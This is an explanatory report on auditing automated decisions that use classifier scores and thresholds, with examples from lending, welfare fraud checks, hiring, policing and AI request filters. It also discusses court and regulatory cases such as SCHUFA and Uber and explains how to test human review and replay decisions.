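# Auditing automated decisions made by classifiers and threshold rules

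## How a score becomes a decision, and what an audit must establish

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely shapes, about a person or a request. Lenders refuse loans this way, welfare agencies pick people to investigate, employers sift job applications, police forces match faces against watchlists, and AI companies divert some of the requests users send to their models. Many of these systems have two parts. A statistical model, the classifier, gives each case a number, the score. A rule then acts on every case whose score reaches a set value, the threshold. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) defines an algorithmic decision-making system as software that assigns a number to its input and performs a task based on that number.

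Besides a classifier and a threshold, a decision system usually includes other parts, such as extra rules (no loans to under-18s, for example) and a member of staff who reviews some cases. Auditing the system means examining it independently, using evidence, against some standard. The auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, a hired firm or a team inside the organisation.

### Fitting a classifier

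Fitting starts with past cases whose outcomes are known. For a lender, these are former borrowers. Each case is a pair (x, y), where x is the facts the lender held when the person applied (income, existing debts, missed payments) and y is 1 if the person defaulted and 0 if not. A learning algorithm searches for a function r that turns x into a number as close as possible to y across all the cases. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses least squares as a simple example, where the chosen r minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

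With unlimited data, the best r would give, for each combination of facts, the share of people with those facts who default, written P(Y = 1 | X = x). No lender can compute that share directly, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts and most combinations never appear in the records. The algorithm has to generalise from similar cases, so a score of 0.20 is an estimate of the share of people resembling the applicant who default.

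An auditor can also question the method's assumptions. It assumes that new applicants come from much the same population as the old ones, and that the decision does not change the outcome. The second assumption often fails. As *Classification* points out, a prediction that a student will drop out may prompt help that keeps the student in school. Somebody also has to define the outcome. "Default" could mean one missed payment or six months of them, and the two definitions would produce different classifiers from the same files.

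The lender turns the score into a decision by refusing an applicant if r(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. *Classification* uses a strict inequality, r(x) > t. The two rules give different results only when a score equals t, but rounding can produce that equality. If t is 0.20, software that rounds 0.196 up to 0.20 before comparing will refuse an applicant whom the lender's written rule accepts. The chapter also calls the score and threshold together a "classifier". Using that word only for the model makes it easier to say which part an auditor is examining.

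### Variations on the rule

Credit is the clearest use of this design, though the output doesn't have to be a yes or no. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions the Apple Card, which regulators investigated after customers complained that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women.

Benefit-fraud checks often use the score to choose whom a human will look at. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that from 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 0 and 1 for risk of fraud, ranked them, and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. When a threshold is set by rank, a recipient whose circumstances and score stay the same can cross it because other people's scores fell.

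Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar model on requests for advances, the early payments that new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit can ask for. DWP's official record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as a probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, staff review requests that score above the threshold. DWP mixes in a control group of other requests and does not tell staff the risk rating or even that a model made the referral.

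Some hiring software applies a threshold without a classifier. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, from the same textbook as *Classification*, describes employers who set minimum qualifications by hand and let a program reject everyone who lacks them. Other systems learn from data. Cobbe and colleagues cite press reports that Amazon shut down a recruiting algorithm because it discriminated against women.

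Face matching uses a similarity score instead of an estimated probability. Some British police forces set the threshold at 0.6 in live street systems and disregard lower scores, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST).

AI companies apply this design to requests. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put separate classifiers in front of the model to detect possible misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. A weaker model answers the requests they flag. The company tuned the filters cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic acknowledged that a later, stricter version of the filters flags harmless coding requests more often. Such filters can also have more than one threshold. *Building Production-Ready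 Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes those with scores between two thresholds to a language model that uses more.

### A lender with 10,000 applicants

To count the errors such a rule makes, suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default if they got the loan. Its classifier estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.20 or more.

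| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (score 0.20 or more) | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Accepted (score below 0.20) | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A real lender could not fill in the top row, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The invented table includes those outcomes, so every error measure can be calculated from it.

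| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who would default | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| True positive rate (recall) | Share of defaulters whom the lender refuses | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| False negative rate | Share of defaulters whom it accepts | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| False positive rate | Share of repayers whom it refuses | 900 / 9,000 | 10% |
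| True negative rate | Share of repayers whom it accepts | 8,100 / 9,000 | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of refused applicants who would default | 600 / 1,500 | 40% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of accepted applicants who would repay | 8,100 / 8,500 | 95.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants whom it sorts correctly | 8,700 / 10,000 | 87% |

"Positive" here means the bad outcome, as is common when the task is to find high-risk people. For this lender, a false positive is therefore a good customer who is turned away. *Classification* warns that this usage often causes confusion, because in hiring a positive is usually the person who gets the job.

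The false positive rate and precision are easy to mix up because both concern the same 900 people. They are 10% of the 9,000 applicants who would repay, which may seem tolerable, but 60% of the 1,500 whom the lender refused, so precision is only 40%. The two percentages differ so much because repayers outnumber defaulters nine to one. Even though the lender refused most defaulters and only a tenth of repayers, it refused more repayers than defaulters.

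The gap is widest in the police figures. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were true. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, but POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not on the watchlist. The true positive rate can't be calculated from either percentage, because it depends on how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert. Anthropic's 5% is the share of all sessions that were flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it corresponds to the lender's 15% refusal rate.

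Accuracy is the best-known measure but the least useful one here. A lender that approved every applicant would be right about the 9,000 who repay and wrong about the 1,000 who default. Its accuracy would be 90%, three percentage points higher than the classifier-based rule's, even though it would catch no defaulters.

These measures all describe the rule at one threshold, whereas calibration describes the score itself. A score is calibrated if, among the applicants who receive any given value r, a share r goes on to default: P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r. For example, about 20% of applicants scored 0.20 should default. If the lender's score is calibrated, the average score among refused applicants must be 0.40, since 40% of them would default, while four in five applicants at the threshold of 0.20 would repay.

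A threshold rule depends heavily on calibration because, as lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain, one cut-off for everybody makes sense only if the score means the same thing for everybody. Still, calibration is a weak guarantee on its own. A classifier that gave every applicant a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated for this lender but would not help it decide whom to refuse. Calibration can also hold overall and fail within a subgroup. And because it describes everyone who shares a score as a group, *Classification* stresses that it does not make the score any one applicant's own probability of defaulting.

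### A readable threshold above an unreadable score

Anyone can understand "refuse at 0.20 or more". Whether anyone can understand how an applicant came to score 0.23 depends on the classifier.

The body mass index is a very easy score to understand. It is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so someone who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms can calculate that they score 22. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of using the index, with a threshold of 30, to pick out people at risk of diabetes, though it overstates the risk for tall people. Logistic regression, which the course notes *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* present as a common score function, is still manageable. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total from log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) into a probability. With a dozen inputs,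 a patient person could redo the calculation by hand.

Rotterdam's score was much more complex. The model took in 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective assessments, and ran them through 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine simple tests to a person's file, such as whether the person was female, for a total of up to 4,500 tests. Each tree produced a value, and each new tree corrected the errors of the trees before it. The software then combined and rescaled all the values into one number.

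Braun and colleagues had the model file, the code that built it and, through Rotterdam's mistake, the training data. Few outsiders get as much. They still learned how the model treated gender by testing it rather than by reading it. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, scored both, and compared the results person by person. Hauer and colleagues argue that it is normal for reading not to be enough. The code that fits a model does not determine the model, because the result also depends on the data, the settings and sometimes the order in which the data arrive, and the fitted model is too complex to understand by inspection. In their view, source code is not sufficient for understanding a system's behaviour, and for most purposes it is not necessary either, since an auditor can submit artificial cases and observe the results.

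### Auditability and its neighbours

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the operator can establish what a decision system did, why, and whether it was justified. People often use transparency, explainability and accountability interchangeably, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates them. It defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use. Explainability makes those processes understandable to people. Auditability is a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed beforehand, including the documents, logs and data trails that make such an evaluation possible.

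The invented lender could have plenty of the first two and little of the third. Suppose it publishes its threshold and list of inputs, and tells each refused applicant that high existing debt was the main reason. A regulator still could not tell whether the debt figure belonged to the right person, or know that 900 of the 1,500 would have repaid. DWP's record is a real case of partial disclosure. In it, the department describes the model's purpose, output and human review, and reports that the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as a random sample does. It withholds the model's version, architecture and data description, so readers have very little with which to test its claims.

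Verma and colleagues go further and hold that a system can be auditable even if it is not inherently transparent or explainable. Yet they also list the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing. The two positions are compatible because different audit questions require different access to the model. Counting how many refused applicants would have repaid requires data on outcomes but no knowledge of how the model works. Finding out why one applicant scored 0.23 requires access to the model's internals, or at least the ability to experiment on it.

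Accountability differs from auditability because it is a relationship between people. A lender with flawless logs but no regulator can be audited, but it isn't accountable to anyone. Hauer and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues both use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing recommender systems, adds that the relationship needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority.

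Cobbe and colleagues offer the most worked-out account of what an operator must keep for any of this to be possible. They call it reviewability and derive it from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision by a proper process, and seldom whether the decision was right. They apply the same view to automated decisions and divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

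- Commissioning: procurement, problem definition and impact assessment.
- Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training and testing.
- Decision-making: deployment, use and consequences.
- Investigation: audit and disclosure.

This list deliberately includes little about the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start in the purpose somebody chose or in the way staff use the output, and that an explanation of the model will not reveal them. They also describe an "unwitting opacity", which arises when nobody thinks to record the decisions that later turn out to matter. But keeping everything can overwhelm a reviewer and endangers people's privacy. Operators should keep records that are accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will ask for them.

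The legal model is limited, however, because judging a rule takes more than checking procedure. A court that examines only the process could find nothing wrong with the invented lender, which may have approved its threshold properly and applied it correctly. The lender still turns away three good customers for every two defaulters it stops. Cobbe and colleagues do want records of the fairness and effects of decisions, so their framework can supply the evidence needed to judge the rule.

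### Four questions for an audit

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* supplies a useful distinction here, which it takes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because nobody fixed the rule in advance or applied it consistently. It can also be arbitrary because the rule, however consistently applied, has no good reason behind it, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. An audit has to rule out both, and between them it has to measure how the rule performs. That gives four questions:

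1. Which rule did the organisation authorise?
2. Did the system apply that rule in this case?
3. How often does the rule err, and against whom?
4. Did the organisation have good reasons for choosing it?

The lender's authorised rule includes the 0.20 threshold, the version of the classifier, the inputs, and any exceptions, with the name of whoever approved them. These details can be hard to establish. In its public register, the Municipality of Rotterdam states that its algorithm does not process age, but Braun and colleagues list age among the inputs of the model the city gave them. The entry may describe another version, in which case an auditor has to find out which version scored each person.

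To establish whether the system applied the rule in a given case, an audit must check the facts as well as the software. The textbook chapter describes a care-assessment system in which an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A program can process such an entry faultlessly and still get the case wrong. Cobbe and colleagues therefore insist on records of what actually happened, since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

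The lender's table shows how often the rule errs. Showing whom it errs against requires the same table for each group of applicants. The journalists in Rotterdam could show that certain people scored higher, but they could not make even one such table because the city, citing privacy, did not give them the data on who had committed fraud.

An audit must assess the reasons for a decision rule separately from its error rates. Those reasons must justify both the threshold, which should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, and the choice of outcome to predict. The textbook chapter recounts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an American health-care algorithm meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated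 how much they would benefit.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the rule achieves enough. DWP told a parliamentary committee that its advances model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. It argued that its wider controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud. An auditor would have to weigh the direct savings against the burden on honest claimants whom the model flags. DWP reports that when staff approve a flagged request, the median payment arrives one day later than an automatic one.

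## Finding who or what makes the decision

DWP credits its advances model with savings from requests that staff reviewed and rejected. If reviewers looked into each request and found signs of fraud, they made the decision, and the model only selected which requests they reviewed. But the threshold in effect made the decision if they rejected whatever the model flagged. This is less likely at DWP, where reviewers never see the risk rating, but many organisations do show it to them.

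To find where a decision is made, an auditor can trace one finished case from the data to the outcome. At each step, the auditor asks whether a different result would have changed the outcome, with the later steps left as they were. Suppose a lender gets its scores from a credit agency, and one applicant scores 0.23.

| Point | Who controls it | What happened | What would have changed the outcome |
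|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Credit agency and applicant | The file shows debts and a missed payment | A correction that brought the score below 0.20 |
| Score | Credit agency | 0.23 | A classifier that gave a score below 0.20 |
| Threshold | Lender | 0.20, so the software proposes a refusal | A threshold above 0.23 |
| Extra rules | Lender | The applicant is over 18 and no exception applies | An exception, for example for existing customers |
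| Human review | Loan officer | The officer confirms the refusal | An officer able and willing to accept the applicant |

This refusal depended on several points at once. A 17-year-old with a score of 0.05 is a simpler case because the age rule requires refusal whatever the score. An auditor who studied the classifier would learn nothing about that refusal.

The data row needs more suspicion than it usually gets. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in which some child welfare workers manipulated a risk assessment tool in a state that required them to follow it closely. When that happens, the person filling in the form makes the decision, even though the file shows an ordinary score.

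### One company's score, another's threshold

A credit agency holds records from many lenders, and each lender knows what a default would cost it, so it makes commercial sense for the agency to compute the score and the lender to set the threshold. But if a rejected applicant complains, both can truthfully answer that part of the decision wasn't theirs: the agency didn't reject the application, and the lender doesn't know why the applicant got that score.

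A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, because of negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors went into the calculation or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether computing the score was itself a decision.

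Whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered SCHUFA depended on who or what made the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

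A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The question was whether a score that one company sends to another counts as a decision. The CJEU held that it does when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. They also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, since the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant and the bank generally could not.

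An auditor can therefore address part of the legal question by counting how often the lender follows the score. If the invented lender refuses all 1,500 applicants who score 0.20 or more, the agency's score plainly plays the determining role that the CJEU described. If the lender regularly accepts people above that threshold because of other information about them, the case is weaker. The judgment sets no percentage, and it does not relieve the lender of responsibility for the threshold. Another lender with a cut-off of 0.25 would have accepted the applicant on the same score, and the CJEU left open whether the bank's own refusal is a second automated decision.

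The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to the trade publication PPC Land in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

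The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. If a lender uses no such data, an auditor in the UK would go straight to checking whether the safeguards work, while an auditor in the EU would first ask which exception permits the automation.

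### The Uber fine

The central issue in the largest case so far under Article 22 is the one in the last row of the table. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022.

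The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts by itself. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations were temporary for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent for low customer ratings. The authority treated them as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, who had seen the decision, reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that suspected fraud included taking needless detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

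Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated a decision to deactivate a driver permanently, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that none became permanent without human review. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News in *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had discontinued the policies long ago and pointed to its human reviews and appeals process for drivers. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, in October 2026.

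The two sides seem closer on temporary suspensions than the size of the fine suggests, since Uber's reported defence is mainly that the suspensions were short. On permanent suspensions, they disagree about a fact that case files should settle. For each of the 126 drivers, an auditor would want to know whether someone opened the file before the account closed, what that person saw, and whether reviewers in the same position ever kept a driver on. The right to appeal doesn't answer these questions, because a driver who appeals has already stopped earning.

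### Testing whether a review is real

Even where a person signs off every case, the review may be a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Where reviewers rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends presuming that the decision is automated.

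The Dutch data protection authority set out ways to check whether human intervention is meaningful in a draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), published in March 2025. The final version followed that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The simplest check is the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the system's output. The authority treats it only as a starting point, and the invented lender shows why. Suppose a loan officer reviews all 1,500 refusals and reverses 30 of them, or 2%. This low rate doesn't necessarily mean the officer was negligent, even though 900 of the 1,500 would have repaid, because an officer who sees only what the classifier saw has little basis for picking out those 900.

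A high reversal rate can also mislead, because the officer may add nothing to the score. If an officer reversed 300 refusals at random, on average 180 of those applicants would repay and 120 would default, a repayment rate of 60%. An officer who reversed only refusals at the threshold would reach about 80% if the score is calibrated, even while knowing nothing beyond the score. The auditor can check for this because applicants whose refusals are reversed get their loans, and the lender finds out whether they repay. The officer adds something only if these applicants repay at a higher rate than their scores predict.

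The time a reviewer spends on each case is easier to measure but harder to interpret. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum, since the time needed depends on the decision, but it cites research on social media moderators who typically had a few seconds for each item. An auditor can sit with reviewers, time them, and compare the result with how long it takes to read the file.

Sitting with reviewers also shows the auditor what is on their screens. A red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little without a scale. If the lender's screen shows only "refuse", applicants with scores of 0.21 and 0.80 look identical. Reviewers also need to be able to consider facts the system handles badly. In the Dutch guide's example, an algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

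Staff who have formal power to override a score may not be making the decision in practice if using that power is risky. When Poland's public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm, staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. An auditor who saw only the override rate might have concluded that the profiles were accurate.

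For a stronger test, an organisation can intervene in the process by planting wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them, or by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the score. This helps distinguish reviewers who are influenced by the system from those who would have reached the same view alone. But the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can itself make staff less willing to question an algorithm.

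### What reviewers do with a score

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment that resembled a test with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their experience.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child welfare workers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county had randomly assigned some teams access to a score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score. Reviews took 12.15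 minutes on average, so they were not perfunctory.

The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the middle. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children removed at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score. When the score contradicted their judgment, they usually discounted it, for instance by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or left out the current allegation, as it in fact did. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, a 16 and a 20, and both times the team moved from closing the case towards investigating it. They found no significant association between scores and decisions across the reports.

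That is good evidence that these workers, not the tool, were making the decisions. But it comes from one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and from people who knew researchers were recording them. Transcripts also include only the changes of mind that people say aloud.

A larger trial suggests that a score can influence decisions without visibly overruling anyone. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 reports in another child protection agency so that teams could consult a similar score for some families and not others. Teams with access consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores, but they chose differently, and hospital admissions for injury among the children fell by 21% relative to the control group. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams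 to look at other information, such as how a family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this rests on modelling because no group in the trial left decisions to the algorithm.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, but their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. An average override rate could hide such a pattern, so an auditor should calculate the rate separately for different ranges of the score.

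The rate can also differ between reviewers. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, senior workers were far more likely than junior colleagues to send a report for investigation, even at the same risk score. A family's outcome depended partly on who was on duty, so an auditor tracing one of those cases would need the reviewer's identity as well as the score.

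## Checking the records and replaying a decision

An auditor can trace a decision only as far as the organisation's records allow. Some records describe the system, and staff have to update them whenever it changes. Others describe a single case, and the software has to write them when it makes the decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. The invented lender would need both kinds.

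| Record | What the lender should keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data description | Which past borrowers, from which years, and what counted as default | Judge whether new applicants resemble the old ones |
| Model version | The fitted classifier and the code that prepares its inputs, under a unique label | Run the classifier again |
| Test results | Error measures on borrowers the classifier had not seen, with the date and the tester's name | Compare expected with actual performance |
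| Threshold history | Every value, with its start date, the reason for it and the approver | Find the rule in force on a given day |
| Inputs and score | The exact values the classifier received, its score, the time and the version | Replay one decision |
| Overrides | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, what they changed and why | Separate the software's result from the reviewer's |

The threshold history is the easiest record to keep, but it is also among the easiest to lose. The lender's software may store the threshold as one number in a settings file. An employee who changes it from 0.20 to 0.25 erases the old value unless the lender keeps earlier copies of the file. An auditor can replay a decision without knowing who approved the threshold or why, but cannot tell whether the lender authorised that threshold.

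The lender needs to record the input values themselves, not just a link to the applicant's credit file, because the file changes. Someone who had one missed payment in March may have three by September. Keeping these values for 10,000 people puts their privacy at risk, so the lender also needs to set a date for deleting the records, late enough to give applicants time to complain.

### Replaying one decision

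Take the applicant whom the lender refused with a score of 0.23. With the records in hand, an auditor can repeat the decision in five steps:

1. Retrieve the input values that the lender stored when it decided.
2. Load the version of the classifier that the case record identifies, with the code that prepared the inputs.
3. Run the inputs through the classifier and compare the new score with the stored 0.23.
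4. Apply the threshold in force that day, along with any extra rules, and compare the result with the refusal that the software proposed.
5. Compare that result with the decision the applicant received, and look for a record of human review that explains any difference.

The auditor has to compare the replay with the record at every step, because the final outcomes can match by chance. For example, the wrong version of the classifier could score this applicant at 0.31 and still produce a refusal.

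If the scores differ, the auditor can run the replay several more times. If the score keeps changing, the classifier's output varies from run to run. A score of 0.17 every time suggests that the lender stored the wrong version or that someone altered the inputs after the decision.

If the scores agree but the proposed outcomes differ, the fault is in the rule, and the auditor can usually locate it by replaying a batch of cases. Suppose the auditor replays 1,000 of the lender's later decisions and finds 12 mismatches, all applicants the lender accepted in the same week with scores between 0.20 and 0.25. If the lender refused everyone above 0.25 that week, it was almost certainly using 0.25 as its threshold, even if its threshold history lists a different value. Wrongful refusals only at scores just under 0.20 would suggest rounding instead. Mismatches across all scores would suggest an extra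 rule that nobody wrote down.

When only the final outcome differs from the replay, a reviewer probably overrode the software. Overrides are an ordinary part of the system if the record gives the reviewer's name and reason. Without these, the auditor cannot tell whether the difference came from a considered exception, a favour or a technical fault.

A complete match shows that the system applied the recorded rule to the recorded facts, but those facts may be wrong. If the credit agency had put another person's debts in the file, the replay would reproduce the same unjust result of 0.23, so the auditor also has to check stored inputs against outside evidence such as bank statements. Proving that the records are genuine takes separate tests.

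The auditor, not the lender, should choose the cases to replay, drawing them at random from both acceptances and refusals. If a share p of all decisions would fail a replay, the chance that a random sample of n contains no failures is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean replays are good evidence that fewer than one decision in a hundred would fail, but a sample of that size would probably miss a fault that affects one in ten thousand.

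Replaying some decisions requires more than the person's own record. Rotterdam referred the highest-scoring 10 percent of its welfare recipients for investigation, so replaying one referral would require the scores of everyone in the same ranking.

### Identical CVs, different scores

A replay is simplest when the same input always gives the same score. Logistic regression and decision trees behave this way, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Software that scores with a language model often does not, because these models usually generate text partly at random.

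*Humanless Resources* describes how the campaign group Privacy International tried something close to a replay in January and February 2026, working from the outside and without any stored records. Staff tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, that give each job application a match score. They set up employer accounts, posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to every listing for a role. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's own CV more consistently, giving it 28% in eight of ten applications, but a version that ChatGPT had written scored 55% in one application and 78% in another.

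Talenteria also let employers set thresholds. The testers set it to reject applications scoring below 6 and send those scoring from 6 to 9 to interview. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) notes that they could not tell which rule would apply to a score of exactly 6. All the technologist applications scored below 6, so the software should have rejected every one. It rejected only two, both with a score of 2.83, although others had the same score. It left three legal officer applications unsorted, two with scores below 6 and one with a score of 7.

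The varying scores and the unsorted applications are separate faults, which appear as mismatches at the third and fourth steps of a replay, respectively. Even a perfectly stable classifier would have left the applications unsorted.

In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that scoring qualitative material "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers vary too. It had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with newer ones, changed its scoring logic and let recruiters override scores. It also said it could not comment conclusively on individual results without the test data and configuration details. Manatal did not respond.

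Talenteria's answer shows why the records in the table are worth keeping. The company releases a new version about once a month and lets some customers choose their own OpenAI model. A change of version during the two-month test could therefore explain some of the variation that Privacy International tentatively attributed to a non-deterministic algorithm. A version label beside each score would have shown whether it did. The test showed that the same CV could fall on either side of a threshold of 6, but it used only two CVs for each role, in free trial accounts, so it cannot show how often real applicants lose an interview this way.

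When a system can give different results for the same input, one replay is weak evidence. An auditor should run the stored input through the stored version of the system many times and report how often each result occurs. If a rejected applicant falls below the threshold in only three runs out of ten, chance played a part in the decision, even though those three runs match the log.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

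The EU's AI Act will make many of these records compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists the relevant uses, including recruitment, public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

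A grace period exempts some older systems from the new date. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the duties take effect, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore use an old classifier for years without the new documentation. The recital that explains the grace period does not mention thresholds, so it is unclear whether raising one from 0.20 to 0.25 would count as a significant change.

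The Act divides its duties between the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own classifier is both. If the lender buys scores from a credit agency instead, the agency is the provider.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system's launch. A guide by the Spanish AI regulator, AESIA (2025), reproduces both articles. If a person is refused a loan nine years after launch, the provider has to keep the documentation for only one more year. Neither article gives journalists or applicants access to it.

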